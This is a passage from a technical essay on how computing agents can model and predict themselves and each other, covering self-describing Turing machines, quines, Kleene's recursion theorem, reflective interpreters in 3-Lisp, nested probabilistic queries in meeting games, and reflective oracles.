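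A textbook Turing machine receives all its input at the start and can calculate for any number of steps before it answers. Wentworth's version receives k bits of input and k random bits at every time step. It also emits k bits of output at every step, so, like a brain or a processor chip, it may have to act before it has finished calculating.

Suppose such a machine reads a rain gauge and controls the valve of the garden sprinkler. Its output is two bits long. An output of 11 opens the valve for one step, 10 keeps it closed, and 00 means the machine has not decided, which also leaves the valve closed.

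### A machine as a network of variables

The model has a variable for each part of the machine at each time step t:

- hₜ is the state of the head, including its position pₜ
- sₜ(x) is the symbol in cell x of the tape
- iₜ, rₜ and oₜ are the input, random and output bits
- wₜ is the state of the rest of the world

The probability of a complete history is a product of factors, in which a vertical bar means "given" and ∏ means "multiply over all values of":

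```
P(history) = P(h₀) P(w₀) ∏ₓ P(s₀(x))               start
           × ∏ₜ P(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, sₜ(pₜ), iₜ, rₜ)         head
           × ∏ₜ ∏ₓ P(sₜ₊₁(x) | sₜ(x), hₜ)           tape
           × ∏ₜ P(oₜ | hₜ)                          output
           × ∏ₜ P(rₜ) P(iₜ | wₜ) P(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ, oₜ)    surroundings
```

The last line is one simple way to add the surroundings. Wentworth doesn't specify their details and requires only that later inputs depend on earlier outputs.

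There are infinitely many variables, but each factor is a rule that applies at every step and, for the tape, in every cell. If the head has 100 internal states and the tape uses two symbols, there are 100 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 3,200 combinations of internal state, symbol, input and random bits. A table with 3,200 rows specifies how the head behaves at every step. The rule for the tape is even shorter. The head may rewrite the cell it is on, and every other cell keeps its symbol.

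A computer can answer a question about the first 1,000 steps without the factors for later steps, by the same law that lets a lazy program skip unused coin flips. The head visits one cell per step, so it can change at most 1,000 cells in that time, and every other cell still has its starting symbol.

The few replies to Wentworth's post are about terminology and don't dispute the construction. One reader points out that textbooks call the "head state" the state of the machine. Wentworth answers that in most of science and engineering, a system's state is whatever carries the influence of its past into its future, which for this machine means the head and the tape together. The model therefore has to specify the tape's initial contents, which include the model itself.

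### One text, used twice

If the model had to quote the whole starting tape, itself included, it would run into the same regress as Royce's map. A quine, a program that contains or prints a full description of itself, avoids this. *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores `s`, a text template for the whole program with a gap, `%r`, where the stored text should go. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of `s` and prints the result, which is the same two lines. The program stores the template once but uses it twice, as the pattern for the output and as the text that fills the gap.

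Wentworth's machine can use the same method. Let `text` contain the rules of the model, a program that answers queries about it, and the query itself. It also contains this definition of the starting tape:

```
starting tape = text followed by a quoted copy of text
```

If the text is 10,000 symbols long, the starting tape has 20,000 symbols plus two quotation marks. The machine follows the first copy as instructions and reads the quoted copy as data. If a query depends on the initial contents of cell 15,001, the machine calculates that this cell is in the quoted copy and looks up the 5,000th symbol of the text. It never needs a third copy, because the definition gives a way to construct the whole tape from the one copy it can read.

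*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) solves a related problem more directly. It designs square tiles that form large blocks, which fit together by the same rules as the tiles. Each block contains a small computation that has to use the same program as the blocks one level up. That program is already on the computation's tape, so the machine can read it from there. Wentworth's machine could do this too, as long as it never overwrites that part of its tape.

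Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, guarantees that a program can use its own description in any computable task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states the theorem using a function f that always finishes and turns any program text into another program text. For every such f, some program e behaves exactly like the program f(e).

The proof is short. For any text x, let d(x) be a program that runs x with x's own text as input, then runs the resulting program. Let v be a program that takes x and produces f(d(x)), and let e = d(v). By definition, e runs v with v's own text as input. This produces f(d(v)), which is f(e), and e then runs it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) remarks that Kleene had in essence built a self-reproducing program, long before the first computer.

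For the sprinkler, let f take the text of a starting tape and return a program that answers queries about a machine started on that tape. The theorem provides a text e that gives the same answers as f(e). Those answers are about a machine started on e, so e answers queries about itself. The programs e and f(e) may run at different speeds, but the answers are still correct because both programs describe the steps of the machine that runs e.

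### A prediction that the machine contradicts

Self-description makes it possible to give the machine a perverse task. Wentworth considers a machine that has to predict its first output other than 00 and emit the opposite. The query has two parts:

```
t* = the smallest t for which oₜ is not 00
v  = whichever of 10 and 11 is the less likely value of oₜ at step t*
```

The machine emits 00 until it has found v, and then it emits v.

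Assume for now that the program ignores its random bits and gives only correct answers. If it emitted 11 at step 500, the probability of 11 at step t* would be one. The less likely value would be 10, so 11 would be the wrong answer. By the same argument, 10 would also be wrong. The machine therefore emits 00 forever. In practice, it simulates itself, the simulated machine starts to simulate itself in turn, and the simulation never finishes.

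Since every output is 00, there is no step t*. Wentworth concludes that the fault is in the query, not the model. Even an outside observer with unlimited computing power would find that the query refers to a variable that doesn't exist. The output at step 500, or at any other specific step, does exist and is 00. Wentworth argues that self-reference causes no conceptual problem if we stick to queries about specific variables, though the answers may take a long time to compute.

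The machine can't truthfully use its fourth signal, 01, to report that the query has no answer. Because 01 differs from 00, emitting it would make step t* exist, and the report would be false. Wentworth mentions a consistent alternative, emitting 10 or 11 with probability 1/2 each, but this would need a very different reasoning method from the usual ones.

The diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't give the agent a way to recognise faulty queries in advance. "The first output other than 00" is a good description of a variable in most machines one would want to build. The description refers to something only if the machine eventually emits such an output, and no procedure can determine this for every machine, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. An agent could avoid the difficulty by asking only about fixed times, as Wentworth suggests.

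### The same task with a deadline

Suppose that the machine has to predict whether the valve will be open at step 1,000,000 and then do the opposite at that step. If it hasn't finished its prediction by then, it emits 00 and the valve stays closed:

```
prediction = query("is the valve open at step 1,000,000?")
at step 1,000,000: if prediction = closed then emit 11 else emit 10
```

This query has an answer, because the valve is either open or closed at every step. An outside observer with a copy of the starting tape and a record of the inputs could find the answer by running the copy for a million steps. But the machine can't find the correct answer in time, because it would set the valve to the opposite of whatever it predicted before the deadline. As long as it makes no mistakes, it is still calculating at step 1,000,000, and the valve is closed.

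A faster processor would not help, because it would also reach step 1,000,000 sooner. A cleverer method would not help either. We found the answer without simulating a million steps, but our argument assumes that the machine never reaches a false conclusion. If the machine used the same argument to conclude in time that the valve would be closed, it would open the valve, making the conclusion false. After the deadline, it can work out what happened like anyone else.

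Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives a general version of this argument, based on a theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Suppose some method could find out, within T steps, what any program decides within T steps, where a program that hasn't answered by then counts as deciding "no". Someone could then write a program g that takes a program's text, uses the method to find out what that program decides when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. If g received its own text, the method would have to predict g's answer, and g would give the opposite one. So no such method exists, apart from a small allowance for the time g takes to reverse the answer, and any general method must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. According to Lloyd, Hartmanis and Stearns show that g can run in a number of steps roughly proportional to T².

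The theorem rules out a general method that is always fast enough, but many particular predictions are still easy. Lloyd says he used to look through the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time before ordering the same half plate of chile rellenos as always. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly what he would order. Similarly, a sprinkler controller whose program is "open the valve at step 1,000,000, whatever happens" can predict its own output by reading that one line.

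Wentworth's diagnosis survives this test, since a query about a specific variable does have a definite answer. But his warning that such a query may take a while is too mild for a machine that reverses its own predictions, because that machine can't find the answer before its deadline on any hardware. The failure is also relative to the agent, whereas an undefined query has no answer for anyone:

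| Query | Is there an answer? | Who can find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve at step 1,000,000, if the program always opens it then | Yes | Anyone who reads the program, including the machine itself |
| Valve at step 1,000,000, if the program reverses its own prediction | Yes | An outside observer at any time, or the machine after that step |
| Whether an arbitrary program ever emits anything but 00 | Yes | No method works for every program |
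| First output other than 00, if the program has to emit its opposite | No | Nobody |

### Simulating everything, including the simulation

Even a machine that never contradicts its own predictions can't compute the complete state of its world in time. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) makes the stronger claim that no computer inside a universe can simulate that universe exactly, because the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end.

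*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a computer can, in principle, simulate the universe that contains it. The proof assumes that the universe evolves by computable rules and contains a universal computer, one that can run any program and add memory whenever it needs more. For any length of time Δt, some program makes this computer calculate the state of the whole universe at time Δt, including the computer's own state, and then halt. But the program always halts later than Δt.

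To prove that the delay is unavoidable, Wolpert supposes that the computer has finished by time Δt. Its memory n then describes the whole universe at that time, which consists of n itself and the rest of the world, w. But a description of both is longer than n, because w takes up at least one bit, so n would have to be longer than itself. A simulation that finishes later avoids the contradiction because it describes the memory as it was at time Δt, when it was smaller.

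The delay also stops the regress. Suppose a machine takes ten steps to simulate one step of its world. After a million steps, it has simulated the first 100,000, in which the simulated machine has simulated 10,000, the machine inside that one 1,000, and so on down to a single step at the sixth level. Royce's maps shrink forever, but a simulation can't contain less than one step, so only finitely many levels exist at any time.

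One of Wolpert's examples shows how little such a simulation may involve. The computer copies the starting state of its surroundings, only counts until time Δt, and then calculates their state at that time. Its own state then is easy to describe because it was only counting. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. He also describes a version that calculates one state after another without idling, but it covers only some of the moments in the universe's history.

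*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* also objects that the computer would have to represent all 10⁷⁸ to 10⁸² particles in the universe. Wolpert proves only that self-simulation is mathematically possible. He doesn't claim that our universe has room for such a computer, and his "universe" may be a simplified description of part of a real one. The objection is weaker against Wentworth's model, because a lazy machine computes only the variables a query depends on. Wolpert's proof of delay doesn't apply to such queries either, since an answer about one valve can easily fit in memory. For a single variable, the limits are the ones Lloyd describes.

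### What the construction assumes

Wentworth assumes that the machine starts in a known state, with only a finite part of its tape filled in. The quine supplies this state exactly only if someone wrote the tape correctly. If one symbol of the stored text is wrong, the model describes a slightly different machine. People and animals do not start life with a readable copy of their own design. The state of the surroundings, w₀, can be uncertain, but the model still needs probabilities for it.

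The model also needs the correct local rules. These can include chance, so the model can represent a head that misreads one symbol in a thousand if the table gives that probability. Wolpert's universes follow deterministic rules, but he notes that an extra tape of random bits would extend his results to universes with random rules. Wentworth's random channel serves the same purpose.

Finally, the model must have no causal loops. Suppose the rain gauge could report at step 7 whether the valve will be open at step 8. The output at step 8 depends on the head, which depends on the input at step 7, which now depends on the output at step 8. If the machine opens the valve exactly when the gauge reports "open", two histories are consistent, and the product of the factors is 1 for each, so the total probability is 2. If it opens the valve exactly when the gauge reports "closed", no history is consistent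 and the total is 0. Either way, the factors don't define a probability distribution. When every variable depends only on earlier ones, the total is always 1.

Under these assumptions, the machine has a complete model of its own history, but the model starts at step 0. If the machine simulates itself from that step to find its present state, the simulation will always be behind, so observing the state directly would be quicker.

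### An endless tower of interpreters

Brian Cantwell Smith's doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), introduced 3-Lisp, a programming language in which a program can look at its own present state. It is named after Lisp, an older language whose programs can handle other programs as data. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984), he explains the aim with the example of someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. They need to know what they were doing when they capsized, rather than a general description of themselves, and their conclusions have to change how they paddle.

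An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. In 3-Lisp, an interpreter at level 1, itself written in 3-Lisp, runs the user's program at level 0. Another copy of the interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on without end.

A program can define a reflective procedure, which runs one level above the program that calls it, as if it were part of the interpreter. The procedure receives the expression the interpreter is working on, the current values of the variables, and the continuation, which represents the rest of the computation. One of Smith's examples checks whether a variable currently has a value. Another, called `QUIT`, discards the continuation, which ends the level below. A user who types `QUIT` at the level 1 prompt gets a prompt from level 2, and typing it again brings up level 3, as if the tower had been there all along.

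des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explains how a finite machine can run it. An ordinary program needs an interpreter at level 1. The interpreter at level 2 only runs the interpreter at level 1, and every level above that does the same routine work. Des Rivières calls such levels boring. A program's degree of introspection is the highest level that is not boring, so it is 1 for ordinary programs and 2 for programs that run their own code at level 1.

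A conventional implementation can run any program of degree 1 directly. If it runs one copy of the interpreter, which runs the user's program, it can handle degree 2, and each further copy raises the limit by one. Nobody has to know the degree in advance. The machine starts with no extra copies, and if the program needs another level, it adds a copy and starts again. According to des Rivières's 1983 draft of the same paper, restarting is possible even after the program has interacted with the outside world, because the machine can record those exchanges and replay them.

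Each extra level makes the program much slower. If an interpreter slowed programs down a hundredfold, three extra levels would make them a million times slower. The practical version of 3-Lisp therefore never restarts. When a program needs a higher level, the machine constructs the state that level would have had if it had been running from the start. When the level becomes boring again, the machine drops back down. Dropping down requires care, because the user's code may have left something at the higher level that will matter later.

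The interpreter can run a copy of itself without storing any information about its progress, so the unused levels take up no memory. They resemble the suspended tail of the endless sprinkler list. Smith reports that the program that simulates the entire tower is about 50 lines long. He had not worked out a full mathematical account of the language. Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* later described the tower without relying on reflection.

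A 3-Lisp program can inspect only part of itself. The interpreter's text shows how variables get their values and which step comes next, but not how errors, input and output, or data storage work. Des Rivières says a different interpreter could expose these too, and the result would be a different language. Reflection also gives a program access to its present state but not its future, so a 3-Lisp program that had to predict its own output would have the same deadline as the sprinkler controller.

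The implementation also cannot finish every program. A program whose reflective procedures always need a higher level has no finite degree of introspection, so the machine would add levels forever. Des Rivières compares this to a recursive procedure that calls itself forever, which no one expects a correct implementation to finish.

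## What if the world contains agents who model the modeller?

People try to predict each other, whereas nothing in the sprinkler machine's surroundings tried to predict the machine. If a friend decides where to go by predicting where the modeller will go, an accurate model of the world has to contain the friend's reasoning, which contains a model of the modeller.

A probabilistic program can represent this with a nested query, which is a query made inside a model. Church needs no special machinery for it, because an ordinary recursive procedure can do the conditioning. The `guess` program, which generates mornings until it gets one with wet grass, is an example. A gardener who hasn't looked outside can use it to work out what a neighbour would conclude from wet grass:

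```
rain    = flip(0.2)
opinion = guess()
```

The neighbour's opinion is "rain" with probability 0.71, while the gardener's probability of rain stays at 0.2. The condition inside `guess` applies only to the mornings the neighbour imagines.

*Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) uses this operation to model people who reason about other people. Its examples, which Chen and Chang (2019) summarise in a set of slides, include a coordination game, a puzzle about islanders who deduce their own eye colour, and a general program for games in which two players take turns, such as tic-tac-toe. The game program keeps the rules separate from the players, so a programmer can swap in a player with different habits, but it does not scale to a game like Go.

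Conversation also involves this kind of reasoning. Hearers usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were. In a model that Stuhlmüller and Goodman discuss, the hearer reasons about a speaker who chooses words by imagining a hearer. Suppose that "all red" and "only some red" are equally likely beforehand. A literal hearer of "some" gives "not all" a probability of 1/2. A speaker who knows that all the apples are red can truthfully say "all" or "some", and chooses each in proportion to the probability that a literal hearer would then give to "all red". That probability is 1 for "all" and 1/2 for "some", so the speaker says "some" a third of the time. A speaker who knows that only some are red always says "some". A hearer who models this speaker therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4,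 and another round of this reasoning raises it to 5/6.

### The meeting game

Alice and Bob want to meet at a bar but cannot contact each other. There are two bars, the Crown and the Anchor, and each friend leans slightly towards the Crown:

```
lean()       = if flip(0.55) then Crown else Anchor

alice(depth) =
    bar = lean()
    if depth = 0 then return bar
    if bob(depth - 1) = bar then return bar else return alice(depth)
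```

Bob's program is the same with the names swapped. At depth 0, a friend just follows the lean. At depth 1, Alice imagines a Bob who follows his lean, and she keeps her choice only if they would meet. At depth 2, she imagines a Bob who is imagining her, and so on.

Let p be the probability that the imagined friend goes to the Crown. The probability that Alice and the imagined friend both choose the Crown is 0.55 × p, and the probability that they both choose the Anchor is 0.45 × (1 − p). Given that their choices match, Alice's odds of choosing the Crown are therefore 11/9 times the imagined friend's odds, and each further level of modelling multiplies the odds by another 11/9.

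| Depth | Probability of the Crown | Chance that two friends at this depth meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.821 |
| 20 | 0.985 | 0.971 |

Deeper reasoning slowly turns a slight preference into a near-certainty. The friends would do better to go straight to the likelier bar, since they would then always meet. But an agent that conditions on success makes each choice in proportion to how often it succeeds, instead of always making the best one.

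If we delete the line for depth 0, no run ever ends, so the program is undefined in Church. We can still look for consistent beliefs. The odds of the Crown must equal 11/9 times themselves, which is possible only if its probability is 0 or 1. Either works as a convention, because if everyone always goes to the Anchor, that is the place to meet. The reasoning alone doesn't determine which one we get, so the answer depends on the bottom level. In this version, the probability of the Crown approaches 1 as depth increases, unless it starts at exactly 0. But if the bottom friend goes there with probability only 0.01, it takes 23 levels for the Crown to become the more likely choice.

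The bottom level matters more when the friends respond more strongly to each other. Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe a common decision model in which an action's weight grows exponentially with its expected value. Suppose a meeting is worth 10 points, and each friend gives a bar a weight equal to its lean multiplied by e^(10 × the chance of meeting there). If the friend at the bottom goes to the Crown with probability 0.49, friends at deeper levels become almost certain to go there. With a probability of 0.48, they become almost certain to go to the Anchor.

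### Sharing the work between levels

The program for the meeting game is very wasteful. Alice at depth 10 returns a choice only when her own lean and the ten leans below it all agree, which has a probability of about 0.0015. She needs about 650 bottom-level choices to produce one of her own, and at depth 20 she needs about 280,000. Exact enumeration is also wasteful. Each level evaluates the one below once for each bar, so depth 20 needs 2²⁰, or about a million, evaluations at the bottom.

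Almost all of this is repetition, because every call to `bob(3)` samples from the same distribution. The program can avoid the repetition by storing the whole distribution, which is one probability for each bar. Depth 20 then takes twenty short calculations. Stochastic memoization wouldn't work here, because it would store a single draw and each attempt needs a new one.

In *Monolingual Probabilistic Programming Using Generalized Coroutines*, Kiselyov and Shan let a model call an inference procedure and use the resulting table. In their example, a particle moves at random between eight positions, and calling inference inside the model reduces the running time from exponential in the number of steps to linear. The same feature can represent agents who reason imperfectly. Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands heads, with equal probability, and someone estimates its chance of heads from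 two flips. The true chance is always at least 0.3, but the estimate is at least 0.3 with probability only 7/8, because a fair coin may land tails twice.

Storing distributions works only if every chain of calls eventually ends. If a call leads back to itself, a program that waits for the stored result will wait forever. The 2012 algorithm by Stuhlmüller and Goodman avoids this by building a graph with one node for each distinct call. When it reaches a call that is already in the graph, it links to the existing node and continues with the results found for that call so far. If it later finds another possible result, it continues from the same point with that result too. Each node then becomes an equation. The algorithm solves equations together only if they depend on each other, and it orders these groups so that each one uses results it has already found. For the language model, the algorithm's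 running time grew linearly with depth, while the running time of the usual sampling methods grows exponentially.

The islanders puzzle is a harder test. Everyone on an island can see everyone else's eyes but not their own, and anyone who discovers their own eye colour must announce it at noon and leave. A visitor tells the whole tribe that at least one of them has blue eyes. A lone blue-eyed islander would see no other blue eyes and leave on the first day. If there are two, each expects the other to leave that day, sees them stay, and leaves on the second. By the same reasoning, four blue-eyed islanders leave on the fourth day.

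To decide what to do, each islander has to simulate what all the others were thinking the day before, and those simulated islanders have to do the same for the day before that. Stuhlmüller and Goodman's algorithm shares one calculation among all agents in the same state of mind, whether real or imagined. On any day, all islanders with the same eye colour are in the same state. In a version of the puzzle with random choices and four blue-eyed islanders, the algorithm computed a very high probability that all four would leave on the fourth day. General sampling methods could not handle even this small population. Because the model is a program, it is easy to change. Chen and Chang note that one extra line covers islanders who raise a hand by accident 10% of the time.

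### Errors from sampling inside sampling

When there are too many possibilities to list, a program has to estimate the inner query from samples. Rejection sampling, as in `guess`, gives exact samples but is slow when the evidence is unlikely. Many systems instead draw a few samples, weight them by how well they fit the evidence, and return one with probability proportional to its weight. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018) shows that this can produce errors that remain however many samples the outer program draws.

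Suppose the gardener's neighbour hears a report of rain from someone who is right nine times out of ten, so the correct probability of rain is 0.69. If the inner query that simulates the neighbour uses only one sample, there is nothing to compare it with, so the evidence has no effect and the simulated neighbour's probability of rain stays at 0.2. With two samples the probability is 0.33, with ten it is 0.61, and with a hundred it is 0.686. If the inner query always uses two samples, running the outer program a billion times will give a very precise estimate of 0.33 instead of the correct 0.69.

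Rainforth found that Anglican, a probabilistic language built on Clojure, by default behaved as if it used exactly two inner samples. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, a textbook from the same year, likewise says that languages of the time handled nesting in much this way. With N₀ outer samples and N₁ inner samples for each of them, the mean squared error is approximately

σ²/N₀ + δ²/N₁²

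where σ and δ are constants that depend on the model. Both numbers of samples have to grow for the error to disappear.

This makes deep nesting computationally demanding. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves that with D levels of nesting and T samples in total, the best guaranteed rate for the mean squared error is proportional to T^(−2/(D+2)), if each level depends smoothly on the one below. To reduce the typical error tenfold, a program without nesting needs 100 times as many samples. With one level of nesting it needs 1,000 times as many, and with three levels 100,000 times. The rate is the same as without nesting if the inner query has finitely many possible inputs, because the program can then estimate the answer for each input separately and reuse it.

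Rainforth also offers a simple repair, which is to use more inner samples for later outer samples than for earlier ones. If the nth outer sample uses about √n inner samples, the estimate converges to the correct answer without the program having to revise its earlier work. In his test, the results were indistinguishable from those of a very large reference calculation. The repair is unnecessary when the outer program uses only the inner query's total weight, as a score. In that case, an estimate of the weight that is right on average is good enough, even with a fixed number of inner samples.

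### A language for reasoning about reasoning

Nested models are also easy to write incorrectly. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) give the example of Zoe, who wants to find Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he has chosen. A programmer might pick a bar at random for each of them and give extra weight to the runs in which they meet. They then almost certainly meet, because the weight changes where Ali goes as well as where Zoe goes.

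Suppose there are two bars, Ali is at the first with probability 0.6, and Zoe values a meeting at 10 points. In the faulty program, they meet with probability 0.99995. In a correct one, Zoe expects 6 points from the first bar and 4 from the second, so she chooses the first with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or 0.88, and they meet with probability 0.58. Chandra and colleagues say that even experienced programmers often make this kind of mistake.

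*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces memo, a language that rejects such programs before running them. Each choice in memo belongs to a named agent. The word `chooses` makes a random choice for an agent, `thinks` contains that agent's model of the others, and `observes` conditions the agent's beliefs. Zoe's program can mention Ali's bar only as she imagines it, so she has to average over her uncertainty. If the programmer forgets the average, memo reports an error. The paper also extends the example to a second day, when Zoe, having met Ali once, can infer where he probably works and look for him near there.

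memo answers a query by listing every combination of possibilities in large arrays, which a graphics processor can work through in parallel. The developers' introduction to memo reports programs at least three times shorter than before and speedups of at least 3,000 times. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports that earlier models could take weeks to write and days to run, and that researchers at nine universities now use the language.

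This speed requires every variable to have finitely many possible values. A programmer can divide a continuous range into small steps, consider only the million shortest programs, or choose a point where the endless street stops, but lazy evaluation was meant to avoid this kind of truncation by hand. Caching has a similar limit, because it saves work only when the same few states of mind keep coming up. An agent who wants to model both an unbounded world and other people's views of it can't get the full benefit of either technique.

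Combining nested queries with unrestricted recursion is difficult even in theory. If every query had an innermost one, we could define the meaning of the innermost queries first and work outwards. In *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"*, Zhang and Amin give a formal semantics for a language where this is impossible, because recursion and nested queries can each contain the other.

### What a depth limit gives up

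Every meeting program that halts has a bottom level, and each friend models the other as exactly one level shallower. If Alice's depth is a and Bob's is b, Alice is right about Bob only if b = a − 1, and Bob is right about Alice only if a = b − 1, so they can't both be right. For example, two friends at depth 2 each expect the other to choose the Crown with probability 0.599, but each chooses it with probability 0.646.

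More evidence can't correct this mistake. Alice could consider several possible depths for Bob and learn from his behaviour which fits best, but her own depth is never among them. If Bob is as deep as she is, her prior has no grain of truth, because it gives his actual depth zero probability.

In the meeting game, the error shrinks as the depth increases, and at depth 20 each friend's prediction is off by only 0.003. But in the islanders puzzle, one missing level can change the outcome. With four blue-eyed islanders, everyone can already see that someone has blue eyes, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and everyone knows that too. The visitor's remark adds only the fourth level and those above it, so an islander who can follow just three levels would learn nothing from it and have no reason to leave.

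In some games, the error never shrinks. Suppose that Bob owes Alice money, so she wants to meet him and he wants to avoid her. Alice's program is the same as before, but Bob keeps his choice only if the two bars differ. Their probabilities of choosing the Crown then go round in a cycle:

| Depth | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
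| 4 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

Alice and Bob each act on the other's probability from the row above, so when they reason to the same depth, both predictions are wrong by about five percentage points, however deep they go. If Alice chooses the Crown with probability 0.55 and Bob with probability 0.5, each is responding correctly to what the other does. This pair is a fixed point of their two programs, but it does not appear in any row of the table, so two friends with the same depth limit never reach it.

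## Can self-prediction be consistent without cutting the recursion short?

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an idealised device that directly supplies fixed points like the one Alice and Bob never reach. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that answers one kind of question in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the same oracle.

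Let M be a program that halts with probability one and outputs 0 or 1. The query O(M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. A reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is 1.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be 1, 0, or random with any probabilities.

Separate calls are independent, so a question that gets a random answer may get a different one next time.

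A halting oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program halts, would not be enough for self-prediction. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines, but it can't in general predict other machines that have one.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose the sprinkler controller asks whether it will open the valve with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If 1 means "open", its program is

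```
M() = 1 - O(M, 0.5)
```

M can refer to its own text, as a quine does. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, and the rules would require x to be 1. If x were above 1/2, they would require x to be 0. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, so the valve opens half the time.

If this program used an ordinary query instead of the oracle, lazy evaluation would never return, because answering the query means running M, which makes the same query again. The same happens with Wentworth's machine. The oracle version makes one call and halts, so anyone with the oracle could confirm the probability of 1/2 by running M many times and counting the outcomes, which isn't possible with "f returns not f".

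The controller can correctly predict the probability that it will open the valve. It finds this probability to within a thousandth by making ten queries, each of which halves the range of possible values. It can't find out whether it will open the valve this time, because the call that determines its action is independent of all the others.

Small changes to the program change the set of consistent answers:

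| Program | Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of O(M, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposite of O(M, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Same as O(M, 0.5) | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

In the last row, any of the three values makes the oracle's answers true, and the rules don't favour one over another.

### Why such an oracle exists

For the program that does the opposite, the rules can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis shows x, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and the vertical axis shows the probability that the rules then require. The graph is at 1 for x below 1/2 and at 0 for x above it. At exactly 1/2 the rules allow any probability, so a vertical line joins the two levels. The oracle is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, which is halfway up the vertical line. Randomising is essential because if the oracle had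 to give a definite answer every time, the vertical line would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

The general proof does the same for every program and every p at once. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an infinite list that gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. They call a new list a correction of an old one if it meets two conditions. The new list's oracle answers must follow the rules for the old output probabilities, and each program's new output probability must match what the old list gives after one step of computation. For example, if a program's first step is a fair coin flip, its new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two programs that remain after heads and tails. A list that is a correction of itself describes a reflective oracle.

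Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires that every list has at least one correction, that any mixture of two corrections is also a correction, and that the corrections don't jump in a way that leaves gaps. The rule for ties satisfies the last two conditions by allowing every probability between 0 and 1.

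The proof also covers programs that may never halt. For these, the oracle must answer 1 if the probability of outputting 1 is above p, and 0 if the probability of outputting 0 is above 1 − p. If neither condition holds, it may give either answer. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any value from 0.3 to 0.5. For "f returns f", which never outputs anything, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.

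### Two agents and one oracle

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2

where the values lie between 0 and 1. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and acts on the answer.

Suppose Alice still wants to meet Bob and Bob still wants to avoid her, but each now picks the better bar instead of choosing in proportion to past success. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If Bob goes to the Crown with probability b, Alice's comparison program outputs 1 with probability b. If Alice goes there with probability a, Bob's comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. Alice's comparison program runs Bob's program, but there is no regress, because Bob's program only makes one call to the oracle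 and halts. It refers to Alice's program without running it.

If a were above 1/2, Bob would always go to the Anchor. Alice would then always go there too, and a would be 0. A value below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so a must be 1/2, and a similar argument shows that b must be 1/2. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, with any randomness coming from the oracle. Their model treats the other players as ordinary parts of the world program, whereas classical game theory needs a separate list of players.

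They also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The definition of a reflective oracle therefore doesn't determine what will happen when a game has several equilibria. Suppose that Alice and Bob want to meet, and that a meeting is worth 1 to each of them at the Crown and 0.5 at the Anchor. There are three equilibria, and the definition allows all of them: both always go to the Crown, both always go to the Anchor, or each goes to the Crown with probability 1/3, in which case they miss each other 4 times in 9 and get 1/3 on average. With depth-limited reasoning, the answer at least came from a bottom level that someone had written down, whereas with a reflective oracle both friends may end up at the worse bar for no reason that either could find.

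### A prior with room for its owner

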